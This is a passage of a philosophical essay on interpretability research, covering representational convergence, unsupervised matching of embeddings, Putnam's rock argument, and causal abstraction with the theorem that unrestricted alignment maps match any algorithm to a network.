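The best-known claim about labelled geometry comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, even though they receive different kinds of input. The paper suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

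The comparison between vision and language models uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and treats each picture and its caption as the same item. Each item has two lists, the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's representations and the ten nearest captions in a language model's. The score is the proportion of items that the two lists share.

However, similarity scores can be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why chance gives larger models higher scores. When a layer has many units relative to the number of inputs, measures such as CKA are well above zero even for unrelated activations. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and larger models have more layers that could match by chance.

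Their correction is to shuffle the labels. They keep one model's activations in order, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and recalculate the score, repeating this many times. If *τ* is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

*s*′ = max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)),

for a measure whose maximum is 1. When the original score is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled score has to be the best of many too. The shuffles are arbitrary matchings of the kind Newman used, but the relation stays the same, so they show how well an arbitrary matching would do.

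Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a distance based on the best rotation of one set of vectors onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for overlap among nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than a whole geometry. The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of the global trend may remain.

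It is also unclear how local these neighbourhoods are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours among many more. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates and 0.8% when there were 15 million. The overlap fell much less for pairs of models of the same kind.

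Koepke and colleagues use a picture of a car to explain the drop. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car because nothing else is close. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model may find a caption about the same make. They argue that ten neighbours out of about a thousand reflect only broad categories, so the local agreement that survived calibration is in fact coarse. The overlap stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, which supports this reading.

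Part of the dispute is about which relation has to match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a global pattern of connections among items, but weakens under comparisons that require distances to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the criteria in a lattice from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about agreement at the top of the lattice, but that the evidence for it comes from overlap among neighbours, which is near the bottom.

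Even full agreement would not show that networks had converged on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' activations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly on the grounds that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a further account of what determines a representation's content, and suggests looking at the tasks a model performs.

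### When geometry determines the labels

If two networks share a geometry, a researcher might not need labels for both of them. Suppose someone has lost the labels of the compass layer but has a labelled copy of the same square. Matching the distances doesn't recover the labels, because the eight labellings related by rotations and reflections of the square all fit perfectly. But if the layer gave (0, 3) for north and (2, 0) for east, with south and west as before, all six distances would be different from one another, so only one labelling would match a labelled copy of that figure.

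*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two models of the same data. The distances in each model and the density of the data across the space determine a unique matching if and only if no rearrangement of the data preserves both. This condition nearly always holds in principle, because a tiny irregularity is enough to break a symmetry.

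The theorem also requires the two models to agree on distances, but straight-line distances between activations often differ between models. Syrota and colleagues instead use the length of the shortest path between the corresponding data points that stays within the range of possible data. This distance is the same for any two models that keep different data points apart and vary smoothly with the data, but it still depends on how distances between pictures or other data are measured. Some common training methods can also create symmetry by pushing activations towards an even spread over a sphere, which looks the same after any rotation.

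Symmetry causes more trouble in practice than the theorem suggests, because researchers often choose regular sets of inputs. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, study algorithms that look for the matching *π* with the lowest cost

L(*π*) = Σ (D¹ᵢⱼ − D²_π(i)π(j))²,

where D¹ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the first system and D² gives the distances in the second. A symmetry of the first system rearranges its items without changing any entry of D¹. Applying it before *π* therefore leaves the cost the same, and no amount of computing can tell the two matchings apart.

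Their main example is nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel. Increasing the search 64-fold barely reduced the average error, from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points, the same algorithm always found the right matching. Varying the colours' saturation and brightness helps, but adding more evenly spaced hues would not.

Xu and Kanan then tested 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models. They split the units of each set into two halves and tried to match the colours in one half with those in the other. With the nine regular hues, 75.3% of the matchings were badly wrong. Before looking at any model, they had also chosen nine colours to avoid symmetry, and with these 2.2% of the matchings were badly wrong. The regular hues were not perfectly symmetrical in any of the models' activations, so near symmetry was enough to cause failures.

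This affects reports of rings in activation space. If the months lay on a perfectly even circle, 24 labellings would fit equally well, and a nearly even circle might be almost as hard to label. The neat shapes researchers like to report often provide the least information about which point is which.

### Matching without labels

Several groups have tried to recover labels from distances alone. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same kind of ratings, giving each colour as a web colour code. An alignment algorithm, run 500 times from different starting points, searched for the matching between colours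 that distorted the dissimilarities least. The researchers used the labels only to check the result.

The table compares each set of judgements with those of people with typical colour vision. "RGB" and "LAB" are standard ways to describe a colour with three numbers. A random matching would get about 1.1% of the colours right.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation, using labels | Colours matched correctly without labels |
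|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations but very different matching rates, so a high correlation does not guarantee that individual items match closely. The matching rate can also mislead. When Xu and Kanan matched the human judgements of 93 colours, some nearly identical pair always swapped places, so they never got every colour right, even though the average error was small. Kawakita and colleagues compared answers to prompts, not activations, so their result is about how GPT-4 judges colours, not how its layers arrange them.

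*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between different models' text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. It learns from one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, so no passage has embeddings from both. It trains one network to translate embeddings and another to tell the translations from real embeddings. Further penalties apply when translating an embedding there and back doesn't return the original, or when translation changes the dot products between embeddings.

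To test it, Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one out of 8,192. The correct one was closest in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Six of the 20 results are weak evidence, since the models shared an ancestor and their vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched. Without the penalty for changing dot products, accuracy on one of these pairs fell from 91% to about zero, so preserving a specified relation was essential.

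Vec2vec was less reliable on medical records, where its accuracy in translating between models without a common ancestor ranged from 1% to 60%. Its translations into CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, were right at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Matching pictures with words is harder because the two models never receive the same kind of input. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) started with ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors for all the pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for several descriptions. With only ten classes, a computer can check every matching. With the best vision model, the matches were correct 80% of the time on one set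 of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% by chance.

Larger problems need approximate methods, and these can fail even if the distances contain enough information. For one pair of models, the best matching got all ten classes right, but two common approximate methods got only about 34% and 38% right. For problems with more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues selected classes whose distances agreed well across the two models, which required the true labels. Accuracy still fell as they added classes.

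Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, moved from classes to individual pictures and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, groups each model's vectors into 30 clusters, matches the clusters by their arrangement, and then refines the match with a rotation. They measured error as the proportion of captions closer to a picture than its true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GeoWarP's average error was 0.154, whereas CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scores 0.0006. Vec2vec was close to chance. Distances alone could therefore place a picture near captions of roughly the right kind, but could seldom identify its own caption.

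Even this coarse success is unreliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the same matching procedure on 21 pairs of models, five times each. Counting an error above 0.05 as failure, it failed in 68 of 105 cases. The procedure's own score could also be high for wrong matchings, so someone without labels might not notice the errors. When Yin and colleagues combined seven sets of vision activations into one space and three sets of text activations into another, none of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from about 0.146 to 0.010. But to combine them, they had to know which vision vectors came from the same picture and which text vectors came from the same text, so they avoided labels linking pictures to words by relying more heavily on labels within each.

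### Why these successes do not refute Newman

These experiments are consistent with Newman's theorem because the researchers chose in advance which relation to preserve. In the colour study it was judged dissimilarity, and in the others it was some form of dot product or distance between vectors. If any relation were allowed, the algorithm could not pick out a best matching of the 93 colours, because for every matching there is a relation on GPT-4's colours that copies the human one exactly.

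The successes show that a named relation can carry a lot of information. GPT-4's ratings were enough to identify 85 of 93 colours, which could hardly happen by luck. This also goes beyond Lutz's point that someone can know a structure without knowing which object is which. If the structure has no symmetries, comparing it with a labelled copy is enough to determine which object is which.

The labelled copy is essential, though, because matching two unlabelled sets of colours shows which dots correspond but not which dot is red. A successful match also doesn't explain why the arrangements agree. Those of two text models may agree because the models learned from similar text, in which case the match is evidence about their training data as much as about the world.

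### What the labels assume

An input label records that a particular input caused a particular activation vector. This isn't a structural fact, because it goes beyond how the vectors are arranged. Russell, as Landini reads him, and Votsis rely on a similar assumption when they link each percept to its causes. Their assumption is hard to check because nobody perceives the causes, but it is easy to check for neural networks, since the researcher supplies the input and can repeat the test. Using input labels is still a departure from pure structuralism, and is part of the reason the comparison can fail.

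Someone also has to choose the inputs, and the choice can change the result. Xu and Kanan compared how differently their 93 sets of activations arranged nine colours, measuring the difference as one minus a correlation. The median difference between two sets was 0.555 with the regular hues and 0.101 with the nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry, so the same models looked much more alike on the second set of colours. Much of the apparent difference on the regular hues was probably unstable, since even two halves of the same layer often failed to match.

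It isn't always obvious what counts as the same input, either. A language model produces different vectors for "May" in different sentences, so a researcher who reports one vector for "May" has chosen a sentence or taken an average. Researchers who compare pictures with text have to decide which caption belongs to which picture. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between neighbours fell when each item could have several valid partners, as pictures and descriptions usually do.

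Finally, a label identifies the input to the network but not what that input represents. Suppose the compass network receives four patterns of ones and zeros. The activation vectors and the distances between them would be the same if its designers had called those patterns spring, summer, autumn and winter. The claim that one of the patterns means north relies on what the designers intended or on how the network is used.

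## Causal organisation and matching any network to any algorithm

Distances and input labels don't describe what activations do inside a network, so researchers often make causal claims. They claim that a network carries out certain steps, and that changing the state that stands for one step changes the later steps accordingly. Such claims can also become trivial, although they seem safe from Newman's objection because no later layer responds to an arbitrary ring defined on a network's random weights. Philosophers had already found this problem with claims about causal organisation when they debated whether a rock implements every computation.

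### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof for an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07:

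1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Its states during the first minute, *s*₁, therefore all differ from its states during the second, *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇.
2. Let *a* be the state of being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and let *b* be the state of being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
3. The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA.

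Newman copies a relation onto a set by matching the set's members in any way he likes. Putnam uses the same freedom to copy a sequence onto a rock by grouping the rock's states, provided the rock has enough different states.

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only a single run of the automaton, which doesn't show what the rock would have done in other circumstances. A rock that implements the automaton has to go from *a* to *b* whenever it is in *a*, but a slight change in its surroundings might have sent this one to a different state. Many automata also have states that they don't enter on a particular run, and the rock needs counterparts for those too. Chalmers doesn't object that the groups are unnatural, since he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

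This requirement is easy to meet, as are the modal repairs that philosophers have tried for scientific theories. Chalmers shows that adding a clock and a dial is enough. The clock steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The dial setting determines the starting state and the clock's steps provide the states that follow, so any system with both parts implements every automaton that has no inputs.

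Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the next state depends on what the machine receives. But Chalmers finds that any system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. An input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose a device outputs zero whatever number it receives, and also keeps a list of its inputs. The device also implements a much more complicated automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless, because each list of inputs can stand for the state that the prime tester would have reached.

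Chalmers concludes that the states of these automata are too simple. He proposes automata whose states have several parts, each with its own value and its own rule for changing. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate region for each part, and the regions have to affect one another as the rules require. A list of past inputs doesn't meet these requirements, and he expects very few physical systems to have the structure of a complex automaton of this type.

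In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened under different conditions. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for rocks or brains, because a researcher can run a network again with a different input or overwrite one of its activations and observe the result.

### Testing a network for an algorithm

Researchers use the theory of causal abstraction to make such tests precise. The theory treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a rule. It treats a network the same way, with the network's units as the variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's under which matching interventions have matching effects.

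A standard test case is the task (a=b)=(c=d). The input is four items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists have given versions of this task to children and chimpanzees to study how they reason about relations. An obvious algorithm computes whether a equals b (B₁) and whether c equals d (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. When each item is 0 or 1, the four units in the first hidden layer give max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d) and max(0, d − c). The first two units are both 0 if a equals b, and otherwise one is 1, so together they encode B₁. The other two encode B₂ in the same way. The later layers answer "yes" if all four units are 0 or if each pair contains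 a 1.

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input, the base, with the corresponding part from another input, the source:

1. The base input is (1, 1, 1, 0). B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the answer is "no". The hidden units give (0, 0, 1, 0).
2. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), for which B₁ is false. The hidden units give (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's value of B₁ with the source's. Both variables are now false, so the algorithm predicts "yes".
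4. In the network, copy the first two units from the source run into the base run, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Each pair now contains a 1, so the network answers "yes", as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. After the 45-degree rotation of the compass layer, for example, both units respond to all four directions, so copying one unit from another run would mix east–west with north–south. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts an activation vector into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable, replace one variable's coordinates with those from another run, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. For the rotated compass, φ only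 has to reverse the rotation.

The usual way to find φ is distributed alignment search, which trains the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses this method to look for each variable in a few dimensions of an activation vector. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can align the same algorithm with the same network.

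Alignment maps relax Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own region. A variable needs only its own coordinates after the map φ has rearranged the layer, so the strength of a causal claim depends on which rearrangements are allowed.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

If φ can be any invertible function, very little of the claim is left. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the following:

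> Let A be any algorithm that solves a task, and let N be any network that meets the five conditions below. Then there is an alignment map under which N gives the output that A predicts after every interchange intervention.

The conditions are:

- **Countable inputs.** Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text or digital images.
- **No shared activations.** No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
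- **Reachable outputs.** For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector makes the rest of the network prefer that output to all others.
- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- **Success.** The network solves the task.

The proof works by building a list of answers into the alignment map. Suppose a layer has two units, and the algorithm stores only B₁, then computes the answer from B₁, c and d. If each item is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs, which we can number from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers.

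1. No two inputs share an activation vector, so each vector identifies its input. Let φ send the vector for input *n* to the point (*n*, *n*). Either coordinate alone is now a complete record of the input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to B₁. The base input 1110 is number 14, so it sits at (14, 14), and the source input 1000 is number 8, at (8, 8). Swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 14).
3. No input produces (8, 14), so we are still free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The 8 tells us that B₁ is false, and the 14 tells us that c is 1 and d is 0. The algorithm's answer is therefore "yes".
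4. Let φ⁻¹ send (8, 14) to any unused activation vector for which the later layers answer "yes".

There are 16 × 16 = 256 such points. Sixteen of them come from actual inputs, where the network already gives the right answer, and we can deal with the other 240 one at a time. We use only the facts that the network has a different vector for each input and can output "yes" and "no".

The same method works for infinitely many inputs. If one activation vector clearly produces a given output, so do all the vectors in some small region around it, and a countable list of swaps can't use all of them. Sutter and colleagues then extend φ to the rest of the activation space. Their construction doesn't require φ to be smooth or even continuous.

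### Enough members again

Newman's theorem requires a set with enough members, and the condition that no two inputs produce the same activations has a similar role here. It ensures that a layer has as many different vectors as there are inputs, so an alignment map can recover any distinction that any algorithm makes among the inputs.

Without this condition, an algorithm can fail to match. In the hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues, the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) produce the same four hidden activations. Suppose an algorithm stores the item a and compares it with b later. If we replace a with 1 from another run, a still equals b for the first input but not for the second, so the algorithm predicts different answers. The network can't produce different answers, because its hidden state is the same in both cases. No alignment map, however complicated, can therefore match this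 algorithm to this layer.

But many networks seem to meet the condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly does, if we ignore computer rounding. They also trained small networks on (a=b)=(c=d), compared the hidden states for 1,280,000 inputs, and found no two the same. Nine repetitions gave the same result.

The theorem also requires correct outputs, which Newman's does not. In this respect it is closer to Ketland's result that, beyond getting the observations right, a Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about how many objects there are. If any alignment map is allowed, "this network implements this algorithm" adds little to "this network gives the right outputs" except that the network is large enough and that different inputs produce different internal states.

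Chalmers came close to the theorem with his input memory, since a layer that gives every input a different vector is a record of its input. He avoided the trivial result by requiring separate regions for separate variables, but unrestricted alignment maps remove that protection. Geiger and colleagues discuss this older debate, which Sutter and colleagues don't mention, and describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

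### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

A map that someone could construct in principle might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps. They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation space, and nonlinear maps made from invertible neural networks of adjustable size.

Their first experiments used networks with three layers of 16 units, trained on (a=b)=(c=d), where each item was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the network makes the two comparisons early and then combines them. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most complex maps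 reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was correct because they had trained it into the network. The task had six items, a to f, and the answer was "yes" if c=d and at least one of a=b and e=f was also true. One algorithm checks "a=b and c=d" and "c=d and e=f", and answers "yes" if either is true. Another checks "c=d" and "a=b or e=f", and answers "yes" if both are true. The two algorithms give the same answer to every input.

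They trained some networks to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in their second layer. Linear maps then scored almost perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. When they trained networks on the other algorithm, linear maps scored about 65% for the first. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect scores to both algorithms in both cases, so their scores did not show which one the network had learned. This is stronger evidence than the results on random networks, because one algorithm was correct for each trained network. It is weaker support for linear maps, because the training had put each variable in its own units, where a linear map can easily find it.

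The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A typical input is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of each of four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

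Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on all four models while their weights were still random. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, making it harder for a map to extract the relevant information.

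The theorem doesn't explain the results for models that can't do the task, because it assumes that the network succeeds. The alignment map probably does the task for these models. Accuracy is measured on runs with a swap, and after each swap φ⁻¹ determines which activation vector the later layers receive. A powerful enough map can compute the right name itself and produce a vector that makes the later layers output it, even if their weights are random.

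The complexity of the map needed to find the algorithm fell during training. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a nonlinear map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

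This pattern inclines Sutter and colleagues to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so these maps too may have learned part of the task. The results suggest that training makes the variable easier to find. Reporting only that an alignment map exists leaves this out, because a map also existed before training.

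### Finding a map

One algorithm for (a=b)=(c=d) stores the first item unchanged and uses it later to compute the answer. Its interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50% with all three types of map. The network may have lost the information about the first item, or the maps may have been too weak to recover it.

Sutter and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found no shared activations. They also trained a nonlinear map on 1,000 interventions, and it scored over 99% on those same interventions by memorising the answers. When they trained it on the full set of 1,280,000, it could not exceed 55% even on its training examples, because there were too many to memorise.

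They also found that the network places inputs very close together if the inputs agree on whether a equals b and whether c equals d. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs that disagreed on at least one comparison. The network still encoded the exact value of the first item, but in differences so small that the limited map could hardly use them. The limited map may have been more informative than an unlimited one, which would have matched the algorithm perfectly without showing that the network had nearly discarded the item.

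Maps can also succeed on new examples for the wrong reason. In the main language-model experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with entirely new names, the maps could no longer align the algorithm with the 410-million-parameter model when its weights were random. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly, and linear maps scored fairly high.

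Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a similar problem with probes. Sutter and colleagues make this comparison and note that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Testing on new names separates the random model from the trained one, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. If a network meets the five conditions, there is a map that works for every possible input, including sentences with new names. "Some map works for all names" can therefore be as uninformative as "some relation forms a ring". The informative claim is that a map trained in a certain way on some names also works for others. That claim can be false, but it is about the training method and the choice of examples as well as the network.

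### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition of implementation that it seems to undermine. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if its state can be re-described with an invertible translation, such as an alignment map, and the resulting variables can then be grouped to obtain the algorithm. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which translations are allowed, and they are willing to allow all of them.

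They illustrate how liberal this is with a circuit for (a=b)=(c=d) that has two internal variables, R and Y. R records whether a equals b, and Y is the final answer, computed directly from all four items. The circuit outputs Y and never uses R. It doesn't seem to compare the two pairs and then combine the results, because it has no variable for whether c equals d.

But a simple translation provides one. Let B₁ be R, and let B₂ be true when R and Y agree. Since Y is true exactly when the two comparisons agree, B₂ is true exactly when c equals d. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed requires changing R and Y together. On the liberal definition, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares the pairs separately.

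Geiger and colleagues defend this result with an interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and saying what would happen if things were different. They argue that even a bizarre translation meets this standard, because it specifies exactly which operations on the network correspond to each change in the algorithm and lets a researcher change one variable while leaving the others alone. They suggest reading the theorem as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm that suits its task.

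Critics could exclude unnatural translations or require an independent account of what a network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues reply that both proposals would need support from outside a purely interventionist view.

They deny that every implementation explains much. They say it would be hard to ask for more than the liberal definition provides if the goal were to account for one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one time. But researchers usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere. They may also want to predict how further training will change it, and the task itself often has no precise boundary.

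Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can solve (a=b)=(c=d) when the items are shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. Failure would show that the child had learned something narrower. A good explanation therefore has to describe the states that the system uses to handle new cases, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that. In support, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira.

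They also overstate how hard it is in practice to find contrived translations. They write that even multi-layered invertible networks could not learn the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first item, but invertible networks learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms. The difficulty of training a map therefore does not reliably exclude unwanted algorithms.

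The liberal definition also affects claims about representation. Geiger and colleagues hold that an internal state often gets its content from its role in an algorithm, together with the contents of the inputs and outputs. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, it has a state for every intermediate step of each one. They acknowledge that loose standards for implementation may allow too many claims about representation. They also accept that even the circuit with the unused record can indirectly represent whether two items match. Some philosophers instead tie content to what explains success at a task, which would allow fewer such claims.

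### From truth to explanatory value

Anyone who gives this reply accepts the objection's point about truth. If a network behaves correctly, is large enough and keeps its inputs distinct, then "it implements this algorithm" is true of every algorithm for the task. Geiger and colleagues openly accept this. Their position is similar to Votsis's, who accepted Newman's theorem but argued that structural knowledge could still be informative.

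They do better than Votsis, however, because they replace the trivial claim with one that a test could refute. The map for the random Pythia model failed on new names, unlike the map for the trained model. This difference depends on more than structure, because someone has to decide that a sentence with a new name, or a puzzle with arrows, is another case of the same task, and a training method has to select one map from the many that fit the original examples.

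Generalisation still can't do everything Geiger and colleagues want from it, because success on new inputs doesn't by itself favour one correct algorithm over another. All correct algorithms for a task give the same outputs. A child who succeeds with arrows might compare the pairs separately or reach the answer in a single step. To tell these algorithms apart, a researcher also has to intervene on the intermediate states and check that the same map still works on the new inputs.

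Even this would not exclude the circuit with the unused record. If its rules for R and Y also apply to arrows, the translation into B₁ and B₂ does too, and every swap will have the predicted effect. Changing R alone doesn't expose a mismatch. The change doesn't affect the circuit's output, and because the translation turns it into a change in both B₁ and B₂, the algorithm also predicts no effect. Anyone who denies that this circuit compares the pairs separately has to give R and Y a special status as the circuit's real variables.

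Chalmers's demand for separate regions would give them that status and exclude the translation, since B₂ depends on both R and Y. But it would also exclude the many trained networks that spread several variables over the same units. Allowing only linear maps is less strict because it lets variables share units. It still excludes this translation, because changing B₁ from false to true must turn Y from "no" to "yes" when c equals d, and from "yes" to "no" when c and d differ. Under a linear map, the same change in one coordinate always moves Y in the same direction.

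## Linear and simple mappings as a limit on causal claims

If researchers may use any alignment map, every correct algorithm for a task matches nearly every network that performs it. The most common response is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations or other linear maps. The resulting claim, that some linear map matches the network to the algorithm, can be false.

Interchange interventions take a simple form under a linear map. If one coordinate holds the variable, the swap turns the base input's activation vector into

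new vector = base + [*r* · (source − base)] *w*.

Here *r* is the direction along which the map measures the variable, and *w* is the direction along which the swap moves the vector. They must satisfy *r* · *w* = 1. Under a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same direction, but other linear maps allow them to differ. In the compass layer, setting both to (1, 0) copies the first number from one run to another.

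### Reasons to allow only linear maps

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions, or flat subspaces, in activation space. If this is true, researchers need only linear maps.

The design of networks gives the hypothesis some support, because later layers take in activations through weighted sums. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this works in transformers. Activations in MLP layers affect the rest of the network only through multiplication by a matrix. Attention heads also multiply by a matrix, after a normalisation step. Normalisation is not linear, but the lengths it divides by vary little between examples, so normalising and then multiplying is nearly linear.

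Simple maps also have less capacity to memorise. A single direction has about as many adjustable numbers as the layer has units, and a rotation can't magnify tiny differences between activation vectors. Simple maps can still overfit, which Makelov and colleagues found to be a real concern when they trained a direction on sentences with only a few names.

### Non-linear features and the price of complexity

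Weighted sums do not require each feature to have its own direction, because the next layer can combine several sums. For example, a linear probe on the compass layer cannot separate east and west from north and south, but two ReLU units in the next layer can. Their outputs add up to max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), where *x* is the first number, and this sum is 1 for east and west and 0 for north and south.

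Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, point to growing evidence that trained networks encode some features non-linearly. The work they cite includes a study of recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly and one of language models that use trigonometry to add. (Four of them had earlier proved the theorem on unrestricted maps.)

Their own study includes a case where rotations may be too restrictive. An obvious way to add two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, then add the tens digits along with any carried 1. The language model Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but rotations do not isolate a carry variable in it. The failed search doesn't show whether the model adds in some other way or stores the carry in a form that rotations cannot separate.

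Researchers could respond by allowing slightly more complex maps, but nobody has established how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, either for these maps or for probes. Sutter and colleagues tried a very small increase by rotating the whole layer and then applying a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In their experiments, the linear map had only three adjustable numbers, but it allowed *r* and *w* to differ. With it, they matched the carry variable almost perfectly, but they argued that the match was probably spurious.

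### An inert unit that seems to control verbs

A parasite feature is an apparent variable that an alignment map creates by linking two directions that the network does not connect. One direction separates inputs into two groups, and the other controls some output.

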